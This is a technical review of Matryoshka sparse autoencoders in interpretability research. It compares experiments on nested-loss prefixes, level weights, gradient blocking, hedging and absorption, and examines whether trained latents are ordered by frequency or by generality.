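| Parent with three children | 3 | 20% each |
| Parent without children | 8 | 5% each |
| Child | 9 | 4% each |

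All the features have the same average strength, so sorting by energy puts the three broadest features first, as sorting by generality would. In SynthSAEBench, a child's base firing probability is never higher than its parent's. Average strengths there range only from 4 to 5, so a child can't be five times as strong as its parent on average, which is the awkward case Chanin raised.

A stricter ordering rule wouldn't separate the two explanations either, because a unique order could still be an order by energy. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) extend Matryoshka SAEs so that each latent has its own place in the order. They prove that this removes the freedom to permute latents when the sparse dictionary is otherwise unique.

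Separating frequency from generality would require a dataset in which they conflict. For example, a feature without children could occur on 20% of inputs, while a parent with ten children occurs on 2%. If all strengths are equal, the childless feature should come first according to the energy argument, whereas an SAE that sorted by generality would put the parent first. The SynthSAEBench software lets users change the frequencies and the trees, and training one SAE on the standard benchmark takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single GPU, so the experiment would need little compute.

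## Language-model training runs that vary prefixes, weights and gradients

Language models have no known features to match latents against, so researchers score SAEs on tasks with known answers, such as identifying text about nurses or erasing one concept without disturbing others. The experiments in this section change one setting of the nested loss at a time and compare the resulting scores. Most use activation vectors of 2,304 numbers from layer 12, near the middle of Gemma-2-2B.

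### What the scores measure

Variance explained is the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the reconstructions capture. It treats all directions alike, although the model may rely on some far more than on others. Loss recovered measures the effect on the model itself. The experimenter replaces the activation vectors with their reconstructions, runs the remaining layers and records the cross-entropy loss, which is the model's error in predicting the next token. The usual formula is

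$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_0 - L_{SAE}}{L_0 - L_{model}},$$

where $L_{model}$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{SAE}$ is the loss with reconstructions, and $L_0$ is the loss when zeros replace the activation vectors. Peter and Søgaard report the ratio $L_{model}/L_{SAE}$ instead. With a normal loss of 2.5, a loss of 2.8 with reconstructions and a loss of 12.5 with zeros, the usual formula gives 97% and the ratio gives 89%, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

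The other scores come mainly from SAEBench, a public collection of SAE tests. Its absorption rate, adapted from the first-letter test described earlier, is the share of tokens on which a more specific latent replaces the first-letter latents. Its feature-splitting score is the number of latents needed to detect one first letter.

Sparse probing tests whether a single latent can detect a concept. Bussmann and colleagues used 35 yes-or-no tasks about professions, sentiment, languages, code and news. For each task, they averaged every latent's activation over the tokens of each text, picked the most relevant latent and trained a classifier on its average alone. An SAE scores badly if it spreads the concept over several latents or mixes it with another concept.

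Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from deliberately biased data, such as texts in which every nurse is a woman. A classifier trained on these texts to recognise the profession will partly rely on gender. The experimenter sets the latents that carry gender to zero and checks whether the classifier gets better at recognising the profession. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses several classes, each with its own classifier. Zeroing the latents for one class should make that class's classifier worse and leave the others unaffected.

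### The reference comparison

Bussmann and colleagues trained five Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents and the five levels given earlier, at L0 values from 20 to 320. Each saw 500 million tokens. They compared them with six other types of SAE from SAEBench, matching the order of the training data and the hyperparameters. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
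| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The nested loss cut absorption to about a tenth and lowered variance explained by two percentage points. Some drop is unavoidable once an SAE can no longer use absorption to activate fewer latents. The cross-entropy loss was comparable to that of other SAEs at higher L0.

The Matryoshka SAEs also beat all six alternatives on SCR and TPP. On sparse probing, they beat BatchTopK at every L0, but beat all six alternatives only at low L0. Their latents were about as interpretable as BatchTopK's, as measured by using GPT-4o mini to judge whether a short description of a latent predicts where it fires. When Bussmann and colleagues increased the dictionary from about 4,000 to 16,000 and then 65,000 latents, almost all of the Matryoshka SAEs' scores held steady or improved, while the other types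 often got worse.

The absorption result at layer 12 also appeared in an earlier experiment by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda at layer 8. With 36,864 latents, they measured absorption of about 0.03 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.29 for a BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE's latents also shared less with each other. Smaller SAEs trained to rebuild the decoder directions from a few common parts explained 42% of the variance for the Matryoshka SAE and 55% for the BatchTopK SAE.

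Nabeshima's experiments on the small model trained on children's stories show the same benefit for a single concept. One latent in a 25,000-latent Matryoshka SAE had activations that correlated at 0.98 with those of the "female words" latent in the 300-latent SAE. The closest match in an ordinary 25,000-latent SAE fired only on variants of "she". The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE with 40% as many latents.

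The results were less favourable on a chess-playing model, where the known state of the board can serve as an answer key. Bussmann and colleagues found no clear difference between Matryoshka and other SAEs at L0 values up to 150, and slightly worse results for Matryoshka SAEs above that. They point out that this model's activation vectors have only 512 numbers, so 150 active latents is a very dense code. Still, the result matters because this is the only one of these comparisons with known features.

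### The number of levels

To find out which settings matter, Bussmann and colleagues ran four ablations, changing one part of the method and retraining each time. All four used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and 200 million tokens, less than half as many as the main SAEs used. The researchers don't mention repeating the runs with other random seeds, so small differences between variants could be noise.

One ablation compared three, five and ten fixed groups in a dictionary of 65,536 latents. The lengths in the table follow from the proportions they give, and the scores are relative to five groups:

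| Groups | Shortest prefix | Share of latents in the last group | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,192 | 63% | Loss recovered | Absorption, SCR |
| 5 | 2,048 | 53% | | |
| 10 | 384 | 37% | Absorption (slightly) | Loss recovered, automated interpretability (both clearly) |

Bussmann and colleagues conclude that the exact number of groups isn't critical and that five is a reasonable compromise. With fewer groups, the SAE behaves more like an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

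The ablation changes more than the number of groups. The shortest prefix shrinks from 8,192 latents to 384, far fewer than the 2,304 dimensions of the activation vector. Using ten levels also reduces the full dictionary's share of the total reconstruction weight from a fifth to a tenth. Either change could explain the drop in loss recovered. A cleaner test would keep the shortest prefix at 2,048 and add boundaries after it. The added boundaries would separate more parent latents from their children, without requiring the first 384 latents to reconstruct the activation on their own.

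### Fixed and random lengths

Another ablation compared fixed prefix lengths with lengths drawn from a truncated Pareto distribution, in autoencoders with about 16,000 latents and three, five or ten prefixes. The scores were similar, but random lengths did slightly worse on SCR and sparse probing, so Bussmann and colleagues used fixed lengths for their main experiments.

They also had a practical reason, because random prefix lengths may complicate training on several GPUs. They don't explain how, but one likely difficulty arises when each GPU holds part of the dictionary. A random prefix usually ends partway through one GPU's share, at a different place in every batch, while fixed boundaries can line up with the division between GPUs. All the GPUs also have to use the same random lengths.

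Peter and Søgaard got the opposite result. They trained TopK SAEs on 50 million tokens from layer 2 of Gemma-2-2B, and found that drawing the length uniformly at each step gave better scores than using three fixed lengths. Their scores measure how well a shortened dictionary reconstructs the activations and preserves the model's predictions. They cut the dictionary at many lengths, starting from 5,000 latents, while the fixed version had trained only at 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536. Training with random lengths should help at lengths the fixed version never trained on. Peter and Søgaard didn't measure absorption or concept removal, so their result provides little evidence about either.

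The two experiments also drew their random lengths from very different distributions. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a third scheme, used to train SAEs for testing whether benchmarks can distinguish between them. It trained four Matryoshka variants with three random seeds each, for a total of 12 runs of 300 million tokens. Each training step used the full dictionary and several shorter lengths drawn from a log-uniform distribution between 64 and 32,768, in which every doubling of length has the same probability. The paper also reports that, to its authors' knowledge, Gemma Scope 2 uses this scheme, a detail missing from Google DeepMind's own documents.

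The table below compares the three distributions for a dictionary of 32,768 latents. The Pareto row uses the toy model's exponent of 0.5 and a minimum length of 1.

| Distribution | Median length | Draws longer than 2,048 | Draws longer than 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | 4 | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Log-uniform | 1,448 | 44% | 11% |
| Uniform | 16,384 | 94% | 50% |

The choice of distribution changes the weight on short prefixes enormously, so "random lengths" isn't a single method.

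This also affects how to read the ablation by Bussmann and colleagues. Their fixed lengths roughly double from one level to the next, so the closest random counterpart is log-uniform, not Pareto. If the Gemma runs used the toy model's exponent, the ablation changed both whether the lengths varied and where most of them fell, and either change could explain why random lengths did slightly worse.

Nabeshima informally tried 100 prefixes per batch instead of ten and thought the latents looked similar at a quick glance. If the full dictionary was still included once, its share of the loss terms fell from a tenth to a hundredth. Either this large shift in weight towards short prefixes had little effect on the latents, or the quick look missed the difference. Nabeshima took the trial as a hint that using every possible prefix might not change much either.

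Nabeshima also dropped the re-sorting of latents on the small language model. Without it, reconstruction at a given L0 was comparable or slightly better, and the latents looked reasonable. Sorting had seemed to help recover the latents of medium-sized reference SAEs but hurt recovery for small ones, though Nabeshima recalled this only vaguely and was no longer confident in the case for sorting.

### Level weights

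Bussmann and colleagues tried an alternative to equal weights, making each level's weight proportional to the number of latents it adds. With prefixes of 25%, 50% and 100% of the dictionary, for example, the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. This weighting makes the SAE more like an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

The weighted version matched BatchTopK on cross-entropy loss, which the equal-weight version didn't do with 200 million tokens. But it did worse on absorption and SCR. Bussmann and colleagues kept equal weights because their main experiments suggested that the equal-weight version's gap in cross-entropy closes with more training, higher L0 and larger dictionaries.

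Chanin and colleagues made a different recommendation after a larger experiment. They trained BatchTopK Matryoshka SAEs with K = 40 on 500 million tokens, using prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The full dictionary had weight 1, and each shorter prefix's weight was the next longer prefix's weight times a constant multiplier. A multiplier of 0 gives an ordinary SAE, and a multiplier of 1 gives all prefixes equal weight. They trained ten SAEs with different seeds at each setting.

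A multiplier of about 0.75 gave better results than either extreme on TPP, feature splitting and sparse probing, and absorption remained low. But SCR improved as the multiplier increased, so it was better with equal weights than at 0.75.

Chanin and colleagues also made a probing dataset for seven grammatical categories that the standard SAEBench tasks don't cover, including prepositions, determiners and plural nouns. They expected these very general concepts to appear in the earliest levels, where absorption and hedging should do the most damage.

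The two studies seem to disagree about equal weights, but they tested different amounts of down-weighting. Applied to the five groups in the main experiments of Bussmann and colleagues, proportional weights are close to a multiplier of 0.5:

| Weighting | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Full dictionary | Full dictionary's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
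| Multiplier of 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 1 | 33% |
| Proportional to group size | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 1 | 53% |
| Ordinary SAE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

A multiplier of 0.75 gives the shortest prefix more than five times as much weight as proportional weights do. Quite possibly, a mild reduction in the inner weights helps and a strong one hurts. Both studies found that reducing the inner weights made SCR worse. The gains that Chanin and colleagues report are on TPP, feature splitting and sparse probing, which Bussmann and colleagues don't discuss for their weighted version.

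Chanin and colleagues expected SCR and TPP to measure the same thing and couldn't fully explain why they disagree. One possible reason is that TPP checks for side effects on every other class, whereas SCR checks only one other concept, such as the profession. An early latent that mixes in several related concepts could therefore score well on SCR and badly on TPP. Lower inner weights reduce this mixing, but nobody has tested whether the mixing explains the disagreement.

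A designer can also set the weights through sampling. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* writes the Matryoshka loss as an average over levels, and each training step draws one level from a fixed list. Over many steps, the probability of drawing a level acts as its weight. Each step needs only one reconstruction error, but the gradients are noisier than when every step includes all levels.

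### How much narrow dictionaries hedge

The best multiplier probably depends on the length of the shortest prefixes, because the reason to reduce their weight is to limit hedging, and smaller dictionaries hedge more. Chanin and colleagues measured this in ordinary SAEs by training an SAE on 250 million tokens, making a copy with 64 extra latents, and training both versions on the same further 250 million tokens. An old latent that had been covering part of a feature should lose that part once the feature has its own latent.

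For each of the $L$ old latents, let $\delta_i$ be the difference between its decoder directions in the two versions. The hedging degree is

$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\bigl(\|P_{new}\,\delta_i\| - \|P_{rand}\,\delta_i\|\bigr),$$

where $P_{new}$ projects onto the space spanned by the 64 new decoder directions and $P_{rand}$ projects onto the space spanned by 64 random ones. Subtracting the second term removes the overlap that would occur by chance. The measure uses decoder directions because absorption doesn't change the general latent's.

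In one example, a single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents came to fire on references to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets. As hedging predicts, the "rel" latent had apparently included part of a more specific feature that lacked its own latent.

Across SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was far stronger at 4,096 and below, but even the largest SAEs hedged somewhat. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than L1 SAEs, while the layer and the L0 made less difference. The comparison across sizes probably exaggerates the trend, because adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half but a dictionary of 65,536 by only 0.1%. The new latents in a small dictionary are also likely to take over more common features.

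The first three prefixes used by Chanin and colleagues fall in the range with strong hedging, while only the first prefix used by Bussmann and colleagues does. Reducing the inner weights should therefore help more with Chanin and colleagues' prefixes. Neither team ran its weighting experiment with the other's prefix lengths, so 0.75 is a sensible starting point for short prefixes but has not been shown to be optimal. The β of 0.25 that worked in the toy model, which had a single inner level, is an even weaker guide.

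Chanin's team also tried to reduce hedging by changing the error itself. For their public release of Gemma-2-2B SAEs, they trained a second version for every layer that switched midway from squared error to the plain length of the error vector. In a small example, this should work well. Suppose a parent latent includes a share $\varepsilon$ of a child that is present on a fraction $q$ of the parent's occurrences. The expected error of a level without the child latent is then

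$$(1-q)\,\varepsilon + q\,(1-\varepsilon),$$

which is smallest at $\varepsilon = 0$ whenever $q$ is below one half. With squared error, the minimum is at $\varepsilon = q$.

In practice, the team saw little difference between the two versions, which both explained 72.6% of the variance at layer 12. A likely reason is that the example, unlike the training runs, has no other reconstruction error. If other features leave an error of length $R$ at right angles to the child's direction, the total length is $\sqrt{R^2 + \varepsilon^2}$ when the child is absent and $\sqrt{R^2 + (1-\varepsilon)^2}$ when it is present. For large $R$, both lengths are nearly quadratic in $\varepsilon$, and the minimum moves back to about $\varepsilon = q$. More than a quarter of the variance at layer 12 remains unexplained, so $R$ is probably large compared with any single feature.

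### Blocking gradients from larger levels

Bussmann and colleagues also tested the stop-gradient variant, in which the errors of larger levels can't change the early latents. Since those errors encourage absorption, blocking them should reduce it.

Absorption improved at low L0, but scores for loss recovered, sparse probing and SCR got worse. The researchers didn't pursue the variant, although they thought better metrics or a closer look at individual latents might still show a benefit.

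Nabeshima had tried blocking the gradients from larger levels and found that the later latents became much less interpretable. Weakening these gradients seemed to have a similar effect. Nabeshima had no explanation for this.

Hedging is one possible explanation. With blocked gradients, an early latent keeps its full mixture of child features. In the earlier two-level example, this means it contains 20% of the child feature instead of 11%. The later latents then need larger corrections, which are hard to interpret.

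Chanin said his team let the gradients through in its released SAEs because some pressure towards absorption from the larger levels limits hedging.

Blocking the gradient after the first group may also cause a problem with the decoder bias. The running reconstruction starts from the bias, so only the first level trains it as part of the decoder. The bias would then settle on whatever best suits the smallest prefix and make the full reconstruction somewhat worse. An implementation could avoid this by giving every level its own bias or by blocking only the gradient through the latents' contributions.

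Blocking gradients corresponds to an extremely large weight on the inner levels, so its results fit on the same scale as those of the weighting experiments. The table compares each variant to equal weighting. A dash means the paper's text doesn't discuss that score.

| Variant | Approximate multiplier | Absorption | SCR | Sparse probing | Effect on the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional weights | 0.5 | Worse | Worse | – | Better |
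| Weights shrinking inward | 0.75 | Still low | Worse | Better | – |
| Blocked gradients | Very large | Better at low L0 | Worse | Worse | Worse |

More weight on the inner prefixes generally means less absorption and a worse full reconstruction. Sparse probing seems to peak somewhat below equal weights. SCR gets worse in both directions, so its peak is probably at equal weights or somewhat above. The rows come from experiments with different prefixes and amounts of training, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than the position of any peak.

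### Very wide dictionaries and dense codes

In October 2026, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues found almost no benefit from the nested loss. Their paper, *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, presents a sparse coding method without an encoder and uses BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs as baselines. The Matryoshka SAEs have levels of 4,096 latents, 16,384 latents and the full dictionary, with a separate auxiliary loss for each level. Both baselines trained on 50 million tokens from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with five seeds per setting.

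One of their scores is accuracy on 113 single-latent probing tasks. The other is RAVEL, a test in which the experimenter changes one attribute of an entity in the model's activations, such as the country a city belongs to. Its overall score is the average of how often the intended attribute changes and how well the other attributes stay the same. For both scores, Vafaii and colleagues used the L0 at which each method did best:

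| Dictionary size | Probing: BatchTopK | Probing: Matryoshka | RAVEL: BatchTopK | RAVEL: Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.767 | 0.768 | 0.729 | 0.731 |
| 65,536 | 0.770 | 0.772 | 0.745 | 0.737 |
| 131,072 | 0.773 | 0.773 | 0.751 | 0.739 |
| 524,288 | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.748 | 0.743 |

The probing scores differ by no more than the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of up to 0.004. On RAVEL, the Matryoshka SAEs scored slightly lower at the three larger dictionary sizes, most clearly at 131,072 latents. The paper's own method scored higher than both on RAVEL at every size, and 1.5 percentage points higher on probing at the largest size.

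These results don't contradict the large drop in absorption, because Vafaii and colleagues didn't measure absorption, SCR or TPP. But they do show that the advantage in sparse probing doesn't carry over to every setup, and several features of this one could explain why it disappeared.

One explanation is the density of the codes. The selected SAEs have a target L0 of 200 to 800, versus 40 in the comparison at the start of this section. An SAE allowed that many active latents has less to gain from merging a parent into its child. Density can't be the whole explanation, though, since Bussmann and colleagues still found an advantage over BatchTopK in probing at an L0 of 320.

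The levels also don't grow with the dictionary. In the largest dictionary, 97% of the latents lie beyond the second level and belong to a single group, where the loss doesn't discourage absorption between them. The smallest dictionary has only one inner level, because its second level is the full dictionary. A fairer test for wide dictionaries would add levels at sizes such as 65,536 and 262,144 latents.

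Finally, Vafaii and colleagues whitened the activations, rescaling them to vary equally in every direction. This removes the differences in variance that order the directions in a linear autoencoder. Features can still differ in energy, but the nested loss may have smaller differences by which to order them. The researchers didn't train Matryoshka SAEs with other levels or report the same comparison without whitening, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

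The training recipe may matter as much as the choice of prefixes, weights or gradients. Vafaii and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE with 16,384 latents on the synthetic SynthSAEBench data. By the end of training, 4,923 latents were dead, and the average F1 was 0.56. A revised recipe restarted dead latents during training, lowered the learning rate towards the end and raised the target L0 from 20 to 35. With the same seed, only 495 latents were dead and F1 rose to 0.83. When a Matryoshka SAE is compared with an alternative, the one that scores lower may therefore simply be poorly tuned.

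## The order of latents measured in trained dictionaries

Measurements of trained Matryoshka SAEs give good evidence that early latents fire more often than later ones, but weaker evidence that they are more general. Descriptions of these SAEs often treat the two properties as the same. Most of the evidence for generality comes from tests that ignore a latent's position or from concepts that are both common and broad.

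### How often latents fire at each level

The clearest measurement comes from the 36,864-latent SAE that Bussmann, Leask and Nanda trained on layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B. They didn't re-sort its latents during or after training, so any order comes from the training itself. Bussmann and colleagues give an L0 of 22 for the shortest prefix and 25, 27, 29 and 32 for the longer ones. The differences between these values show how much activity each group adds:

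| Group | Latents | Active latents per token | Share of all activity | Average firing frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,304 | 22 | 69% | 0.955% |
| 2 | 2,304 | 3 | 9% | 0.130% |
| 3 | 4,608 | 2 | 6% | 0.043% |
| 4 | 9,216 | 2 | 6% | 0.022% |
| 5 | 18,432 | 3 | 9% | 0.016% |

The first group holds 6% of the latents and accounts for about two-thirds of all activity. If position made no difference, the average latent in every group would fire on 0.087% of tokens. On average, latents in the first group fire 11 times as often as that, and those in the last group fire about a fifth as often.

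A plot of firing frequency against position shows five groups with a step at each boundary, which fits the earlier argument that fixed prefixes create an order only between groups. The first step is by far the largest, with frequency dropping by a factor of about seven. The sizes of the later steps are uncertain because the L0 values are rounded to whole numbers, so an increase of 2 could be anything from 1 to 3.

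A few very frequent latents can raise these averages a lot. Ten latents that each fired on half of all tokens would contribute 5 to the first group's L0 of 22. The L0 values alone therefore don't show that a typical latent in the first group fires seven times as often as one in the second.

The first group is also not the best possible dictionary of its size, even though it is heavily used. Bussmann and colleagues trained five ordinary BatchTopK SAEs with the same sizes and L0 values as the five prefixes, and the ordinary SAEs explained more variance. The gap in the language model's loss shrank as the prefixes got longer. This is expected if the early latents are a compromise between reconstructing the input on their own and working with the later groups.

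### The frequency curve in Gemma Scope 2

McDougall and colleagues made a similar measurement for Gemma Scope 2, using SAEs trained on Gemma 3 1B. Their measured curve lies between a diagonal, which represents no relationship between position and frequency, and a dotted line above it, which represents a dictionary sorted strictly by frequency. Early latents fire significantly more often than late ones, but they aren't strictly sorted by frequency.

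Their description fits a cumulative plot, which adds up the share of all firings from the first latent to the last. On such a plot, the curve for the 36,864-latent SAE would reach 69% of all firings after the first 6% of latents, 78% after 12.5% and 91% after half.

A strict order by frequency would be surprising. As McDougall and colleagues point out, a latent's contribution to the loss is its firing frequency times the average reduction in loss when it fires, so a rare latent with a large effect can belong ahead of a common one with a small effect. The loss also puts little or no pressure on neighbouring latents to be in any particular order. The nested loss should therefore produce a curve below the dotted line even when it works well.

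The penalty on very frequent latents makes the height of the curve harder to interpret. Its aggressive form removed every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. The first 100 latents can then supply at most 10 active latents per token on average, a tenth of the activity in an SAE with an L0 of 100. Without the penalty, the most frequent latents would probably be near the front, so the penalty likely lowers the start of the curve.

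The L0 penalty may have the opposite effect. If it applied only once, to the full code, early latents could fire at lower strengths than late ones, which would raise the curve. McDougall and colleagues don't say how they applied the penalty, or whether the SAEs in this plot had the aggressive frequency penalty. The curve's direction agrees with the Gemma-2-2B result, but we can't tell from its height how strongly the nested loss alone sorts latents by frequency.

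### Re-sorting latents during training

Positions are harder to interpret when the training code moves latents around. In the original experiments on TinyStories, the dataset of children's stories, Nabeshima re-sorted the latents at every batch so that those contributing most to the reconstruction would appear in more of the prefixes. If the weight on each squared activation is the squared length of the decoder vector, the ranking score is

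$$s_i = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f_i(x)^2\bigr]\,\|d_i\|^2 .$$

For a latent that recovers one feature exactly, this quantity is the feature's energy, which should also determine the order under the nested loss. Re-sorting therefore imposes by hand roughly the order that training is supposed to find.

Sorting can also preserve absorption, because a latent's score reflects anything it has already absorbed. Suppose a parent and child feature have equal strength and lie at right angles, and the child is present in a share $q$ of the parent's occurrences. After absorption, the general latent fires only when the parent is alone, so its score is proportional to $1-q$. The specific latent has the combined direction, with squared length 2, so its score is proportional to $2q$. When $q$ is above one third, sorting puts the specific latent first, and the nested loss no longer penalises the absorption. Single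 words are usually much rarer than this within their category, so the problem would mainly affect broad child features.

Nabeshima at first weakly preferred the latents from sorted training after a quick look. After rechecking the evidence, Nabeshima withdrew support for sorting because unsorted training had done about as well on both the toy model and the language model, with simpler code.

Nabeshima was comparing the quality of the latents, so the withdrawal has little bearing on whether the loss produces an order. But it does make positions in the original TinyStories dictionaries poor evidence on that question. Those dictionaries are more useful for checking whether general latents survive in a large SAE at all.

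### General latents beside specific ones

The best-documented example is the "female words" latent in the 300-latent reference SAE, which also fires on rarer words such as "daughter", "aunt", "queen" and "doll". Its counterpart in the 1,000-latent SAE does not fire on "Lily" or "Sue". Another latent fires on "Lily" instead, along with "Lilly", "Lila" and "Luna".

The 25,000-latent Matryoshka SAE contains all three kinds of latent. Bussmann and colleagues describe a "Lily" latent, a "Sue" latent and a female-names latent without holes. One of the SAE's latents has a 0.98 correlation with the original "female words" latent, as reported earlier.

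This is direct evidence that a general latent can remain intact alongside latents for its specific cases, which is the intended effect of the nested loss. But the example covers only one hand-picked concept. Nabeshima also found a few apparent cases of absorption in the Matryoshka SAEs, though they seemed rarer than in ordinary ones. Bussmann and colleagues don't say where the three latents are in the dictionary, so the example doesn't show that the general one comes first.

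Nabeshima extended the comparison from one latent to whole dictionaries with a score called mean max correlation. For each latent in a small reference SAE, the score takes the highest correlation with any latent in the large SAE, then averages these values:

$$\text{MMC} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R}\max_i\,\operatorname{corr}(g_j, f_i),$$

where $g_1,\dots,g_R$ are the activations of the reference latents and $f_i$ those of the large SAE. The reference SAEs had between 30 and 10,000 latents. At most places in the model, and for the smaller reference SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs scored higher than ordinary ones at the same L0.

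The two exceptions were the first attention layer's output and the residual stream (the running vector that each layer reads and adds to) before any block has changed it. Both are at the very start of the model, where it has done little or no processing, so the activations may contain few general concepts beyond the words themselves. Nabeshima doesn't explain the exceptions.

Mean max correlation measures generality only indirectly, by testing whether a large dictionary keeps what a small one learns. A small SAE has to favour high-energy features, which could be common without being general. Its latents also mix in parts of correlated features. The short prefixes of a Matryoshka SAE have the same problem, so some of its higher correlation may come from both dictionaries learning the same mixtures. The score also takes the best match from anywhere in the large dictionary, so it doesn't test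 the order of the latents.

### Grammatical categories

Parts of speech are a natural place to look for general latents, because a category such as "preposition" covers many words. The grammatical probing test by Chanin and colleagues uses sentences with part-of-speech labels to find the single latent that best detects a category. A good score means one latent covers the category reasonably well, so the test comes closer to measuring generality than a correlation with a small SAE does.

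The search covers the entire dictionary, however, and Chanin and colleagues don't report which level the chosen latents came from, so their expectation that these categories would appear in the earliest levels is untested. The data would be easy to collect, since the test already identifies the best latent for each category.

The team's public release of SAEs includes one example with a known level. A very active latent among the first 128 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B appears to detect prepositions and subordinating conjunctions, though the team calls it very noisy. The usual account of Matryoshka SAEs predicts a broad grammatical latent like this in the first group. The noise could come from hedging, which should be strong in such a short prefix.

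The preposition latent fits an order by frequency as well as it fits an order by generality, because prepositions are among the most common words in English. The release post itself predicts an order by frequency, with the most frequent concepts in the first 128 latents and the next most frequent in the following 384.

### Testing generality at equal frequency

A better test would compare early and late latents that fire equally often. Checking whether parents come before their children wouldn't be enough, because a parent feature is always at least as common as its child, so sorting latents by frequency alone would also put parents first.

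Bussmann and colleagues draw trees of related latents from SAEs of different sizes. To decide whether latent B is a child of latent A, they compute the cosine similarity between the two latents' activations on the tokens where B fires, then multiply it by the ratio of B's maximum activation to A's. B counts as a child if the product exceeds 0.6. The same method could be used to count each latent's children within a single Matryoshka dictionary. If early latents had more children than late latents with the same firing frequency, that would be evidence that latents are ordered by generality.

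Bolik and colleagues tested a related property, whether a noun's latents stay active when the prompt becomes more specific. In their adjective experiment, changing prompts such as "This is a shovel" to "This is a yellow shovel" switched off many of the noun's latents, in Matryoshka SAEs as well as other types. They take the similarity across SAE types as evidence that absorption is not the main cause of the latents switching off.

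Among the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers, about 80% were close to firing on the noun, with values near zero, and only a few were strongly negative. This doesn't rule out absorption, because in the elephant example full absorption brings the general latent's activation to exactly zero.

The experiment could be informative about order if it recorded the positions of the lost latents in the dictionary. If early latents kept firing while late ones switched off, that would suggest that the early ones represent the object in general. Even then, some of the lost latents might represent the wording of the shorter prompt, such as a noun directly after "a", rather than the object.

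### Interpretability by group

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda used the GPT-4o mini test described earlier to compare the interpretability of the five prefixes with that of ordinary BatchTopK SAEs of matching sizes. The shorter prefixes scored slightly higher than their ordinary counterparts, while the later groups of latents scored somewhat lower.

All the average scores lay between 0.84 and 0.88, and the three researchers caution that the differences may be noise. They suggest that later groups may score lower because late latents have to work together with the early ones. Correcting hedging is an example, since a late latent that has to subtract parts of its siblings' directions may be harder to describe than one that represents a feature alone.

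Results from other dictionaries don't settle the question. Bussmann and colleagues found similar scores for their 65,536-latent Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs, but they used 1,000 latents taken from the whole dictionary. An even sample of that size would contain about 31 latents from the first group and 530 from the last, so the average gives almost no information about the early latents. McDougall and colleagues found that frequent latents were slightly less interpretable than rare ones in Gemma Scope 2. If that also held for the SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the higher frequency of the early latents would lower their scores in the comparison between groups.

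None of these scores measures generality. For example, a latent that fires only on the word "the" should be very easy to describe, even though it covers only one case.

### Whether early latents recur across runs

An order would be more useful if the same latents appeared near the front each time someone trained an SAE. Wang and colleagues tested this with ordered SAEs, their variant of the Matryoshka SAE in which a prefix can end after any latent. They compared dictionaries from different random seeds by pairing each latent in one with a latent in the other so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. They call that average the stability. The orderedness is the rank correlation between the positions of the paired latents,

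$$1 - \frac{6\sum_{j=1}^{K}\bigl(j-\mu(j)\bigr)^2}{K(K^2-1)},$$

where $K$ is the number of latents and $\mu(j)$ is the position of the latent paired with latent $j$. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated.

They first used synthetic data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, five of them active on each input. The features had a known order from most to least frequent. With ten seeds per method, the averages were:

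| | Stability across seeds | Similarity to the true features | Agreement with the true order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Matryoshka, fixed prefixes | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Matryoshka, random prefixes | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Ordered SAE | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The two Matryoshka SAEs barely recovered the order by frequency, which seems to conflict with the large steps in the Gemma-2-2B dictionary. A likely explanation is that training didn't recover the features well, since a latent that matches no feature closely has a more or less arbitrary rank. Freedom within groups can't explain such low values, because five equal groups in the right order, with random positions inside each, would still give a correlation of about 0.96. The value for fixed prefixes is also unreliable, because its reported standard deviation is 0.67, several times that of any other method.

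The ordered SAE also had the lowest reconstruction error, which surprised Wang and colleagues because a strict order restricts what the SAE can learn. In a further synthetic experiment, it again had the better order, but its error was higher and its stability was similar to the other methods'. The improvement in order therefore looks more reliable than the improvement in stability.

This could still be an ordering by energy. Wang and colleagues state their theorem in terms of frequency, but all features in the synthetic data have the same strength distribution, so the most frequent features also have the most energy.

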